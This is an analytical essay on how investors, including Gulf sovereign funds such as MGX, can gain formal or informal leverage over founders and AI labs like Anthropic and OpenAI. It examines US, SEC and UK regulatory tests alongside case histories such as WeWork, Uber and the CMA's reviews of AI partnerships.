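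Part of that payment never arrived as planned. Neumann handed over his votes at the end of October, but SoftBank was to buy shares from him and others only later. In December SoftBank changed the order of the payments even though Neumann refused to consent. In April 2020 it canceled the share purchase, arguing that WeWork had not met certain conditions. Neumann sued, and they eventually settled. This resembles the hold-up problem in venture finance, except that the founder had given up his votes before he was paid, so his only remaining leverage was a lawsuit.

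Because of the cancellation, the widely reported 80% stake remained a plan. SoftBank and the Vision Fund owned about 42% of WeWork at the end of October and just over 52% by late December.

SoftBank had its own prospective investors to consider. It was trying to raise $108 billion for a second Vision Fund, according to Bloomberg's *As WeWork Board Mulls CEO Ouster, There Are Echoes of the Fall of Travis Kalanick*. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had put $45 billion into the first fund but planned to reinvest only its profits. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund, had put in $15 billion and was considering committing less than $10 billion to the second. The article did not report that either investor had asked for Neumann's removal. But even without such a request, SoftBank had a reason to look firm about WeWork, its most embarrassing investment, while it was seeking that much money.

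### Uber in 2017

Travis Kalanick's resignation as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 looks similar at first. Aran and Pollman write that he held most of the voting power and could name additional directors, while the investors who pushed him out had only 40% of the votes. Uber was losing billions of dollars, so it had reason to care about future investors.

However, the known pressure was a threat to publicize claims of mismanagement. It came from Benchmark, a venture firm with a seat on Uber's board, which was working with other large investors. Kalanick agreed to resign after two Benchmark partners confronted him at a Chicago hotel, according to Bloomberg. Uber had already gone through months of scandal over sexual harassment complaints and Greyball, a program it used to evade law enforcement, so more bad publicity could have done real damage. Kalanick was also grieving for his mother,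 who had died in a boating accident.

Benchmark sued in August, about seven weeks after Kalanick had resigned, to remove him from the board. Bloomberg mentions the lawsuit before the resignation, which can make the suit look like a cause. The parties settled as part of a deal in which a group led by SoftBank invested in Uber. Kalanick sold almost a third of his 10% stake to SoftBank, and the board grew from 11 directors to 17, which reduced his control.

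New money helped decide who would govern Uber after Kalanick resigned, but this is weak evidence that the need for new money made him resign. Benchmark's threat depended on what it knew and whom it could persuade, so an investor that never intended to invest more could have made the same threat. Investors may have privately warned Kalanick that they wouldn't fund Uber while he ran it, but the reported events can be explained without such a warning.

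### Investors who choose to be lenient

Many investors now promise not to use their power over founders. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, collect evidence that venture capitalists have become less willing to supervise the companies they fund:

- Venture capitalists controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the Series A in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017.
- Outside investors bought an average of 46% of a company in its Series A in 2002 and 30% in 2019.
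- About 15% of companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014 replaced the founder with an outside chief executive within four years. Hannan, Burton and Baron had found a rate of 40% within forty months in a study published in 1996, though the samples differ.

Venture capitalists may neglect governance because too much money is chasing too few good startups. Bill Gurley of Benchmark thinks they neglect it because they are afraid of missing the next big company. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition matters but doubt that it explains everything, because investors could compete by paying more for their shares and still supervise the founder.

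Their explanation starts with how venture funds make money. In one large set of investments, about 6% produced about 60% of the returns. A fund can afford many failures if one company grows enormously, so it wants founders to take big risks. A founder has most of her wealth in one company and would often prefer to be careful. The fund therefore offers her an unwritten bargain in which she takes the risks and the fund protects her job, lets her sell some shares early, or helps her find a new position if the company fails.

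In a worked example, a startup with a risky plan is worth $50 million on average, or about $51.2 million if an investor steps in when things go badly. The founder values running the company at $2 million and has an even chance of losing that benefit under such an investor, an average loss of $1 million. Supervision still produces a net gain of about $0.2 million. But a lenient investor can let her turn some of her shares into cash, and she may value that safety more than a small increase in uncertain wealth, so leniency can make sense for both sides.

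This evidence counts against the idea that investors routinely push founders around, but less strongly than it first appears. The fall in board control provides little evidence about informal leverage, and Broughman and Wansley note that an investor without a board majority may still have control in practice. Such an investor is restrained by its reputation among founders. The fall in founder replacements is stronger evidence, since an investor could bring about a replacement with or without formal power, but it may only mean that investors now prefer to keep founders.

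Reputation may also restrain an investor less in a crisis. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has made protecting founders who run their companies central to its strategy, but in 2016 it pushed for Parker Conrad, the founder of the software company Zenefits, to resign. Conrad had admitted writing software that helped employees get around insurance licensing rules, and the company was missing its revenue targets. He controlled three of the four board seats and could have fought, but he took a severance payment and left.

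Some founders do hold out. Mark Zuckerberg kept running Meta when its share price fell by more than half and investors attacked his spending on virtual worlds. Aran and Pollman attribute his resistance to Meta's large cash reserves, while Zuckerberg has said he would have lost his job several times without voting control. Both explanations are probably right, since his votes kept shareholders from dismissing him and Meta's cash meant he didn't have to ask them for more. Neumann also had voting control, but his company lacked such reserves.

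Broughman and Wansley make the same point about startups in general. Once a company is profitable, its investors can gain little by threatening not to reinvest, and they have only their contractual rights. A company that expands at a loss becomes more dependent on its investors. A lab that moves between profit and loss, as Anthropic did in 2026, may have this kind of protection only while it is profitable.

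### The cases nobody hears about

Aran and Pollman chose most of their examples because the founder had resigned, so the examples can't show what proportion of founders give way. They also cite a broader study by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), which found that within five years of listing on the stock market, 58% of companies with unequal voting rights had changed chief executives, compared with 62% of those with one vote per share. The difference was not statistically significant. Extra votes may therefore protect a chief executive's job less than people assume. But the figures include ordinary retirements, and the chief executive isn't always the person who holds the extra votes.

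The best-known cases happened during crises. When Neumann was negotiating, WeWork had little time and few other sources of money, and nearly everyone who might have helped wanted the same change. A lab with more funding offers than it can accept is in almost the opposite position. WeWork illustrates what could happen if such a lab's sales collapsed while it still had to pay for data centers, but it is a poor guide to the lab's dealings with investors in a good year.

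An investor's influence would also be harder to see in a good year. A crisis produces leaks, board meetings and lawsuits, but there is no public record when an investor declines to recommend a company to another fund, or when a founder turns down an investor's request and raises the money elsewhere. These missing cases could make investors look either weaker or stronger than they are.

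## What a passive stake removes and what it leaves

Neumann and other founders gave way to investors they could outvote, so an investor may keep some influence even without votes. Amodei wanted "purely financial" investment from the Gulf. Lawyers usually call such investment passive, but the word has several legal meanings. US officials use it to decide which foreign purchases to examine and how much a large shareholder must disclose. British competition officials look instead for "material influence", and theirs is the only one of these tests that explicitly covers a company's need for an investor's money.

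### The US foreign-investment rules

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. It can attach conditions to a purchase or recommend that the president block it. Its rules separately treat foreign investors that hold 10% or less of a company's votes solely as a passive investment. According to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, such an investor must have no other purpose, develop none later and do nothing inconsistent with passive investment, such as negotiating a board seat.

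Taken literally, this test is strict. A fund that buys 1% of a lab in the hope of bringing a data center to its own country has another purpose, even if it never mentions the data center. But officials can't observe what a fund hopes for, and a fund that fails the test loses only its special treatment. CFIUS must still find some other ground for acting.

One such ground is control, which eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines broadly as the power to "determine, direct, or decide" important matters through votes, board seats, contracts, arrangements to act together or "other means". The power counts even if the investor never uses it. The prospect of future money could be one of those other means, but it would have to let the investor decide the matter. Amodei expected soft power to make requests a bit harder to resist, which falls well short of that.

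The important matters on the list include moving research facilities, major spending, significant contracts and policies on confidential technical information. A training cluster in the Gulf would involve several of these. A shelved report on surveillance resembles none of them, although the list also covers "similarly important" matters.

The examples in the rules show that an investor's rights matter more than the size of its stake. A foreign company with 9% of the shares has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. A foreign company with 13%, one of seven board seats and only standard protections does not have control, though the board seat would stop it from being passive.

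The rules also list rights that do not amount to control on their own, including the right to buy a pro rata share of later rounds. This is sensible, because a right to keep a 1% stake at 1% doesn't let an investor run the company. But informal leverage comes from the investor's freedom not to use that right. In another example, a foreign company owns 20% of a US business and has signed an "irrevocable passivity agreement" that rules out control. A lab could ask a Gulf fund for a similar agreement and still worry that the fund would skip its next round. To remove that worry, the fund would have to promise more money in a different kind of contract.

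CFIUS can also review some investments that give no control. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) describes these as investments that give a foreign investor certain rights, access to certain information or involvement in a company's substantive decisions. The involvement criterion comes closer to covering informal influence, since an investor can be involved in a decision without voting on it. It would still be hard to apply to anticipated compliance, because the fund takes no part in the lab's decision.

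CFIUS considers whether several shareholders belong to the same foreign government, so buying separately may not make Abu Dhabi's investors look small. In an example in the eCFR, a US investor owns half of a company's votes and five foreign investors own a tenth each. The five have control if they financed their purchases together and vote as a block, but not if they have no arrangement to act together. Mubadala helped found MGX, so officials would have good reason to consider the two investors' stakes in a lab together.

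### When pressure on management ends passive status

Under US securities law, an investor that acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares normally has to file a detailed disclosure called Schedule 13D. A passive investor, meaning one that isn't trying to change or influence control of the company, can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G instead.

In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how far such an investor can go when talking to management. Under the guidance, which the SEC (2017) has updated several times, a shareholder can generally discuss its views on a topic and how they may affect its votes. It may lose its passive status if it also pressures management to adopt specific measures or change a policy. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications Of Shareholder Engagement* gives the example of a shareholder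 that makes its support for the company's directors depend on changes to pay or other policies.

A threat to stay out of the next funding round works the same way, with money in place of votes. According to Mondaq, the central issue is whether a shareholder uses "its voting power or other leverage" to get a specific result, and future funding would count as other leverage. But the pressure must still amount to influencing control of the company, and a demand about one report might be too minor to qualify.

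Hinting would be much safer for the investor. In September 2026 the SEC's staff added that a shareholder does not lose passive status just by contacting a company to understand its public statements. A meeting is also less likely to count against the shareholder if the company requested it, and labs request many meetings with investors when they are raising money.

Antitrust law defines passivity more strictly than securities law. Buyers of large stakes must normally notify the US government in advance, but they may be exempt if they buy "solely for the purpose of investment" and don't intend to take part in basic business decisions. The SEC's staff wrote that a shareholder who tries to influence management on a particular topic can lose this exemption and still be passive enough under securities law to qualify for Schedule 13G.

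The SEC's guidance would do little to restrain a typical Gulf investor in an AI lab. A shareholder that loses passive status has to disclose more, but it can keep applying pressure. The guidance also concerns holders of more than 5%, and MGX's stake in Anthropic appears to be a little over 1%. It became relevant to Anthropic only when the company went public in November 2026, after the private rounds in which an investor's refusal to fund the company would probably have hurt most.

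Investors can increase their leverage by acting together, but the SEC distinguishes bargaining over a price from campaigning for a policy. In November 2026 its staff wrote that investors who jointly negotiate a share sale, even through a lead investor, do not become a "group" for that reason alone, provided each decides for itself whether to take part. A month earlier the SEC had criticized members of Climate Action 100+, a coalition that pressed companies over climate change, for their conduct before a 2021 vote at ExxonMobil, though it took no enforcement action. According to Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions, “Group” Formation* (2026), members who coordinate their votes through such a coalition, and press others to conform, may form a group.

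### The British test of material influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can treat an investment as a merger even if the investor buys only a small stake. The investor must have at least material influence, meaning the ability to affect the company's commercial policy, such as its strategy, budget or major investments. Under guidance the CMA published in December 2025, the investor need not have used this ability.

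A shareholder with more than 25% of a UK company's votes can usually block certain major decisions, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is likely to treat that power as material influence. The CMA has rarely found material influence in stakes below 15%, but it can consider other sources of influence, two of which closely match the parts of informal leverage.

The first is financial dependence. The CMA considers whether a company relies so heavily on an investor that the investor can influence its policy, for example through regular contact with senior managers. The guidance doesn't specify money the company still hopes to receive, though money already paid creates little dependence. The CMA also gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan facility unless the company follows a particular policy.

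The other is anticipated compliance, although the CMA doesn't use that term. A company may be less willing to pursue a strategy because it thinks the strategy would cause conflict with the investor. The CMA can count this reluctance as evidence of material influence, even if the investor has made no demand.

The CMA, citing a 2013 tribunal judgment about Eurotunnel, acknowledges that it must show both that a company depends on an investor and that this dependence lets the investor influence strategic commercial decisions. This is a reasonable limit, since a fund with nowhere better to invest has little leverage even over a lab that needs its money.

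The table applies the rules to a fund and a lab like those in the earlier surveillance example. No regulator has ruled on these cases, so the answers are only an interpretation of the rules. The SEC column assumes the lab is listed and the fund owns more than 5% of its voting shares.

| What happens | Control under CFIUS rules? | Passive status lost at the SEC? | Material influence in the UK? |
|---|---|---|---|
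| The lab shelves the report before the fund mentions it | No | No | Unlikely, but the lab's fear of conflict is relevant |
| The fund asks whether the report is really coming out | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The fund will skip the next round unless the lab shelves the report | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly, if the lab depends on the fund |
| The fund will skip the next round unless the lab builds a data center in its country | Possibly, if the lab cannot refuse | Possibly | Likely, if the lab depends on the fund |

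The UK test goes furthest, but it exists to protect competition. The CMA looks at whether an investor can change what a company sells, to whom and at what price. Softening its criticism of a foreign government would not make a lab a weaker competitor, so the CMA would have little reason to intervene.

The test may also become narrower. The UK government has proposed replacing the CMA's open-ended assessment with a fixed list of factors. Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* reports that the list includes financial arrangements, so the CMA should still be able to consider dependence on an investor. The list doesn't separately include a company's fear of conflict, though the CMA might still consider it alongside a shareholding. The consultation closed in March 2026, and the government was still analyzing the responses when Osborne Clarke's *Knowledge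 Notes* described the planned bill.

### How the CMA judged three AI partnerships

Between September 2024 and March 2025, the CMA decided whether three technology companies had gained enough influence over AI labs for their partnerships to count as mergers. None of the three had significant voting power or a seat on the lab's board, so the CMA had to look at money, computing power and contracts.

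| Investor and lab | Date of decision | Finding on influence | Why the CMA took no further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | None reached | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | The companies had not merged under UK law |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence, but not control | Microsoft's level of control had not changed |

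The clearest statement on funding is in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which says that an investor without formal governance rights may still be able to influence or even control a lab that depends on it heavily enough for money. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

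Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by then. Its votes covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor, and it could not appoint a director. Some of the CMA's evidence of influence came from the period before the companies signed their 2023 agreements, when OpenAI was about to receive $10 billion and Microsoft was both an existing and a prospective investor. But the CMA removed the details from the published decision for commercial confidentiality, so readers cannot rule out that Microsoft was only bargaining over the terms of the new contract.

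Money was only one source of Microsoft's influence. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and had an exclusive license to most of its technology. The CMA concluded that control over computing power let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft's contractual rights could explain this just as well as its money, and the CMA's decision doesn't separate the two.

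OpenAI changed its account during the CMA's investigation. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI may have been more candid the second time, or it may have wanted the regulator's help while renegotiating with Microsoft. Either way, its first denial would have been a poor basis for judging Microsoft's influence.

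The CMA did not conclude that Microsoft could decide OpenAI's policy. In October 2024, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from a group that included investors other than Microsoft. It had also arranged a large bank credit facility and could now buy some of its computing power elsewhere. The CMA considered that the new funding made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. It had opened the investigation after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, but it concluded that Microsoft had influenced those events, not driven them.

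The CMA took no action largely because of timing. It thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and the deadline for reviewing that change had passed. The CMA could have stepped in only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to control. A lab can therefore spend years under an investor's influence, as the CMA defines it, without the CMA having any power to act.

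The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) considered funding as a possible source of influence and found that it gave Google no material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google and had continued to raise money from a range of investors. The CMA read a significant volume of the companies' internal documents and found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. The contacts it saw between the two companies were mostly technical.

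The internal documents make this stronger evidence than a company's denial. But the CMA was looking for deference on commercial matters, such as which products to sell, and had no reason to check whether anyone had softened a safety policy or a political statement. Its decision also predates Anthropic's largest rounds and its first direct sale of shares to a Gulf fund.

Google's shares carried no votes, but it had a contractual right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that a right like this could help an investor influence a company. It thought Google's was unlikely to be enough, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. The companies first signed the letter containing Google's rights in October 2022, but the CMA didn't learn of those rights until April 2024.

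Amazon had similar rights, including one to raise concerns about significant issues facing Anthropic, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. The CMA wrote that these rights could contribute to material influence, but it never decided whether they did. It could not review the deal because Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any relevant market.

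Anthropic is probably too large for a similar deal to fall below the sales threshold today. The threshold is now £100 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic earned worldwide in the first half of 2026.

### Whether removing a state's votes removes its influence

Governments faced a version of this problem before it arose with AI labs. In 2007 and 2008, state funds from the Gulf and Asia bought large stakes in Western banks that were short of capital. Politicians in the United States and Europe feared that foreign governments would use these stakes to steer the banks.

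Law professors Ronald Gilson and Curtis Milhaupt proposed a remedy in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance* (2008). A share would lose its vote when a state-controlled investor bought it and regain the vote when the investor sold it to a private owner. The investor could still collect dividends and sell at the full market price, since the buyer would receive an ordinary voting share. This would give funds that wanted to steer the company less reason to buy, while taking very little from those that wanted only returns. Under Anthropic's contracts, the non-voting shares held by Amazon and Google similarly gain votes when sold.

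A large fund rarely needs to vote to influence a company. Its managers can call the chief executive, who may take the call because the company hopes for more money. The banks that sold shares in 2007 and 2008 needed capital urgently and had few other places to get it, so a fund's freedom to refuse more money could have mattered more to them than its votes did. Suspending the votes might also make influence harder to see, because shareholders and journalists can learn how a fund voted but not what its managers said in private.

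The objection is right about the influence a passive stake would leave, but the proposal would still do some good. A fund with votes can help remove a chief executive who ignores it, and it keeps that power after the company stops needing money. Without votes, its influence ends once the company finds the money elsewhere, so a passive stake is a substantial improvement for a company with plenty of other investors.

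In 2008 a group of sovereign funds agreed on 24 voluntary standards known as the Santiago Principles. Funds that follow them should invest on economic and financial grounds, publish any other considerations that guide their investments, and disclose how they approach their rights as shareholders. For example, a fund that refused to invest in weapons makers would announce that policy. The principles are much less useful against private hints, because a fund that wanted to pressure a lab discreetly would be unlikely to publish its intention.

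Research on sovereign funds as shareholders gives some support to both sides. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) examined about 1,000 purchases of shares in listed companies. Share prices rose when a sovereign fund announced a purchase, but less than when a comparable private investor did. Over the next three years, profitability and sales growth also fell more at the companies sovereign funds had bought into.

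The discount was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and colleagues interpret this as a cost of political influence. If they are right, the results are fairly encouraging for passive stakes, since the damage was worse where funds had more formal power. But investors may also have expected a state fund to supervise managers less closely than a private one, which would produce a discount without any political interference.

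Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010) viewed sovereign funds more favorably in *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*. Share prices rose on average when funds bought and fell when they sold. At just over half of the companies in their sample, at least one later event suggested that the fund was monitoring or influencing the company. So sovereign funds were often not passive in practice, but their involvement did not necessarily hurt other shareholders. A state can help a company it partly owns, for instance by making its dealings with officials easier.

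Both studies measure the share prices and financial results of listed companies. A lab that shelved a report to please a fund would lose almost nothing on either measure and might even gain. The studies therefore offer little evidence on whether a state investor can change a lab's policies, particularly when the investor's influence comes from a funding round that hasn't happened yet.

### What MGX wants and what Abu Dhabi can offer

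MGX's investments are hard to separate from the UAE's politics because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. By June 2026, MGX owned stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Semafor calculated that these stakes gave the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state. MGX was also the Emirati investor in OpenAI's Stargate project.

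MGX seems to be a passive investor in Anthropic by most of the legal tests. It has a small percentage of the shares and no board seat, and there is no public evidence that it has pressed the company to do anything. The CFIUS condition that an investor have no purpose beyond passive investment is harder to judge, because it depends on what Sheikh Tahnoon and his colleagues want.

States want returns from their funds partly to replace other income. The UAE, for example, earns much of its income from oil and will need other sources when oil sales decline. It may also want an AI industry at home, access to US chips and closer ties with Washington. These aims overlap, since a data center in Abu Dhabi could earn money and also give the government computing power it controls. The most useful sign of a non-financial aim would be MGX's willingness to sacrifice returns, such as by accepting terms that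 a private investor would reject or giving up a profitable round over a political dispute. Its purchases at Anthropic show no such sacrifice, since it says it has gained about $20 billion.

There is a strong case that MGX is only a financial investor. Private venture firms and pension funds bought the same shares at the same time for the same reason, to make money. MGX also spread its money across three rival labs, as an investor would if it expected AI to be valuable but didn't know which lab would win. A government trying to capture one lab would have more reason to concentrate its money there.

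A Gulf fund would also take a big risk by making political demands. If a lab leaked them, CFIUS could look more closely at the fund's other US investments, and companies in many industries might stop offering it shares. The UAE needs US government permission to import advanced chips, which it could not easily replace, and losing that access would hurt it far more than one unwelcome report. Abu Dhabi can also get much of what it wants openly. OpenAI and Nvidia are already working on a large cluster there with G42, so it doesn't have to pressure Anthropic for one.

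These arguments are more convincing about threats than about hints or anticipated compliance, which expose the UAE to far less risk. Holding shares in all three labs can also help MGX bargain. In Emerson's terms, MGX has alternatives to Anthropic, so it could put its next billion dollars into OpenAI and still profit from the growth of AI. This diversification makes sense for a purely financial investor and, as a side effect, makes it less costly for MGX to refuse to fund Anthropic.

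Sheikh Tahnoon's government can also offer things an ordinary investor can't. An AI data center needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, and in many places companies wait years for a grid connection. A government that controls energy and planning can shorten that wait. It can also make its ministries and state companies buy a lab's products, or tell them to stop. Semafor reported that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing by June 2026. A lab of that size might therefore find a ready site with a gigawatt of power harder to replace than MGX's money.

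An agreement that makes MGX passive would cover none of this unless the parties wrote it more broadly than usual. It would limit what MGX could do as a shareholder, but it would not bind the UAE's energy companies, planning officials or government customers. They could offer a lab favors, or delay them, without MGX breaking the agreement. The UK test could take this into account, because the CMA considers commercial agreements alongside shares. But the favors may be attractive enough to influence a lab even if the UAE owns no shares in it, in which case the passive stake is not the source of the problem.

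The fund's aims may also change after it invests. MGX could pursue only profit for several years, until a diplomatic crisis made MGX's chairman care about an American lab's public criticism of the UAE. He would have too few votes to force the lab to do anything. But if the lab was counting on MGX for its next round, he could have someone tell the lab that the fund was reconsidering whether to invest.

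## What reduces an investor's leverage: other money and firm commitments

If a Gulf fund told a lab that it was reconsidering its next investment, the lab's level of concern would depend on its replacement capital, meaning the money it could raise from other investors. Anthropic had plenty of replacement capital in 2026, while OpenAI had much less by the end of the year.

### When investors compete for the lab

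Anthropic's funding rounds have tended to grow during fundraising. In mid-2025 it sought $5 billion, raised the target to $10 billion because demand was strong, and closed its Series F at $13 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Business Standard, citing the data firm PitchBook, reported that more than 300 investors have backed the company. When one investor withholds money from such a company, the main effect is to make room for another.

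Sitting out a round has also been expensive. A fund that skipped Anthropic's Series F in protest and invested in the Series H eight months later would have paid $9.65 billion for a 1% stake it could have bought for $1.83 billion.

A lab in this position can make demands of its investors. While raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, OpenAI asked investors not to fund a list of rivals that included Anthropic and xAI, Reuters reported. The request wasn't legally binding. Altman later denied under oath that OpenAI had imposed a general ban. He said it had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

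This was informal leverage of a lab over investors, since those who hoped for a place in OpenAI's next round had a reason not to invest in Anthropic. If they had all stayed away, OpenAI would have benefited because its rival would have had less money and its own investors would have had fewer other places to invest.

OpenAI's investors didn't stay exclusive for long. Sequoia, an early backer of OpenAI, first invested in Anthropic at the start of 2026, according to The Business Times, and Coatue, Founders Fund and MGX have also invested in both labs. Sequoia still took part in OpenAI's round that autumn, so OpenAI evidently hadn't shut it out for backing Anthropic. By then OpenAI may have needed the money too much to enforce exclusivity.

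Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic is also recent. Venky Ganesan, a partner at Menlo Ventures, recalled that when his firm first invested in 2023, "almost nobody wanted to invest." A lab's ability to choose its investors can change within a few years.

### How much of a round one investor supplies

GIC is the best-documented sovereign investor in an AI lab. It has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three rounds that together raised $108 billion, or about 4% of the total. Its share of the Series G, which it led, was probably larger, but even the whole $4.5 billion would have been only 15% of that round. ICONIQ, which manages money for wealthy individuals, has invested more than $6 billion in Anthropic.

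OpenAI has relied on far fewer investors. Of the $122 billion it had raised by March 2026, $110 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to figures in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Losing any one of the three would have left OpenAI at least $30 billion short, as much as Anthropic raised in its Series G.

| Fundraising | Investor | Amount | Portion of the money |
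|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2026 ($122 billion) | Amazon | $50 billion | 41% |
| OpenAI, early 2026 ($122 billion) | Nvidia | $30 billion | 25% |
| OpenAI, early 2026 ($122 billion) | SoftBank | $30 billion | 25% |
| Anthropic, Series F to H ($108 billion) | ICONIQ | over $6 billion | about 6% |
| Anthropic, Series F to H ($108 billion) | GIC | over $4.5 billion | about 4% |
| Anthropic, stock market listing ($107 billion) | Nvidia | $10 billion | 9% |
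| Anthropic, stock market listing ($107 billion) | Google | $10 billion | 9% |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 ($30 billion planned) | UAE funds together | up to $10 billion discussed | up to 33% |

Neither the Qatar Investment Authority nor MGX has published what it paid for its Anthropic shares, but figures from Global SWF, a firm that tracks state-owned investors, give a rough upper limit on the region's contribution. State investors in the Middle East and North Africa spent $102 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost 30% of it on technology, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026). Their technology deals therefore totaled about $30 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI raised $217 billion in private rounds over the same months, so the whole region probably supplied no more than a seventh of that. The count may miss some purchases,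 particularly if MGX was investing other people's money, but the region's share would still be small unless the count missed a great deal.

A lab rarely needs to raise $10 billion from a single investor. Ten investors with $1 billion each will do just as well if the lab has time to find them, and Anthropic has had time. The only investors that can provide $10 billion alone are, more or less, a handful of technology companies, SoftBank and the largest sovereign funds. This short list matters to a lab that needs a very large sum quickly, or whose smaller investors are all losing interest at once.

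### How quickly the money can go

OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investment firms normally propose terms and negotiate. OpenAI was confident enough to present the price to investors as fixed, although it had no lead investor, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026).

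Some investors refused to pay that much, and OpenAI cut its valuation target to $1.25 trillion. Rai's *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (2026) attributed the weak demand to a fall in technology shares and to fatigue among investors who had already put large sums into AI. Some were also waiting to see what Anthropic's shares would cost. OpenAI then lowered its fundraising target to $15–20 billion. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reported that it had received about $11 billion by November 6. A month later it still had $11 billion of the $20 billion, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

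While other investors hesitated, the UAE became more important to the round. In October its funds were discussing as much as $10 billion, a third of what OpenAI then wanted. By November OpenAI wanted less, and the Emirati group was likely to be the largest investor, with a commitment of billions of dollars, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*. SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing only hundreds of millions. The group's exact amount is undisclosed, but if it stayed at $10 billion, the UAE would supply half of a $20 billion round without raising its offer. In Emerson's theory, a party's power can likewise change through no action of its own, as it does for a child whose only playmate makes another friend.

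Rai reported that the deal might also give OpenAI first refusal on new computing capacity that its partners develop in the UAE. This would benefit OpenAI, which was already working on a cluster in Abu Dhabi, and there is no sign that the investors forced it on the company. But it would combine Gulf money and Gulf data centers in one deal, and Amodei's defense of taking the money depends on keeping the two separate.

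A round that barely fills gives leverage even to investors with modest sums. In March 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had to shrink its stock market listing from as much as $2.7 billion to $1.5 billion. Nvidia, CoreWeave's chip supplier, ordered about $250 million of the shares, a sixth of the total. Three investors took half the shares. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that without Nvidia the sale "wouldn't have closed," according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Whipsaws After Heavily Downsized $1.5 Billion IPO*. He added that the same was true of 27 other buyers. He may have meant to play down Nvidia's role, but when a round barely fills, every large buyer can sink the sale.

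Investors also leave, or seem to, for reasons unrelated to a lab's conduct. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a deal under which Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion. The following March, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said an investment of that size was "probably not in the cards," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nvidia invested $30 billion instead. Huang said its $10 billion investment in Anthropic would probably be the last too, according to Babu's *Nvidia CEO Hints at End of Investments in OpenAI, Anthropic*.

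Huang's explanation was that both labs were about to go public, after which Nvidia would no longer get such an opportunity. He turned out to be wrong about Anthropic, since Nvidia agreed in November to buy another $10 billion of Anthropic's shares as part of the listing. OpenAI put off its own listing, which removed Huang's reason, but the press has not named Nvidia among the investors in OpenAI's autumn round. OpenAI therefore lost, or never really had, $70 billion that it might have planned around, though nothing suggests that Nvidia was punishing it.

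In 2026 the Gulf states got a much better excuse to stop investing when the war between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which they export much of their oil and gas. In March an official told Reuters that three of the four largest Gulf economies were reviewing their funds' plans and might reverse some pledges, although the UAE said its own plans had not changed, as Zawya's *UAE says no change to investment plans* reported.

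The expected cuts mostly didn't happen. Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of the year, almost half of it in the United States, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). At the pace of the first nine months, state investors in the wider region would spend $136 billion in 2026. That would be the second-highest annual total on record, though well below 2025, when a Saudi takeover of the video game company EA raised the total.

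Qatar's fund was the only one of the five biggest Gulf spenders to slow down between March and May, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026), though it still joined Anthropic's Series H. Qatar also had a budget deficit of $5.8 billion by the end of June, and its government may have to draw on the fund for the first time. A lab that had counted on Qatari money could lose it for reasons unrelated to the lab's conduct.

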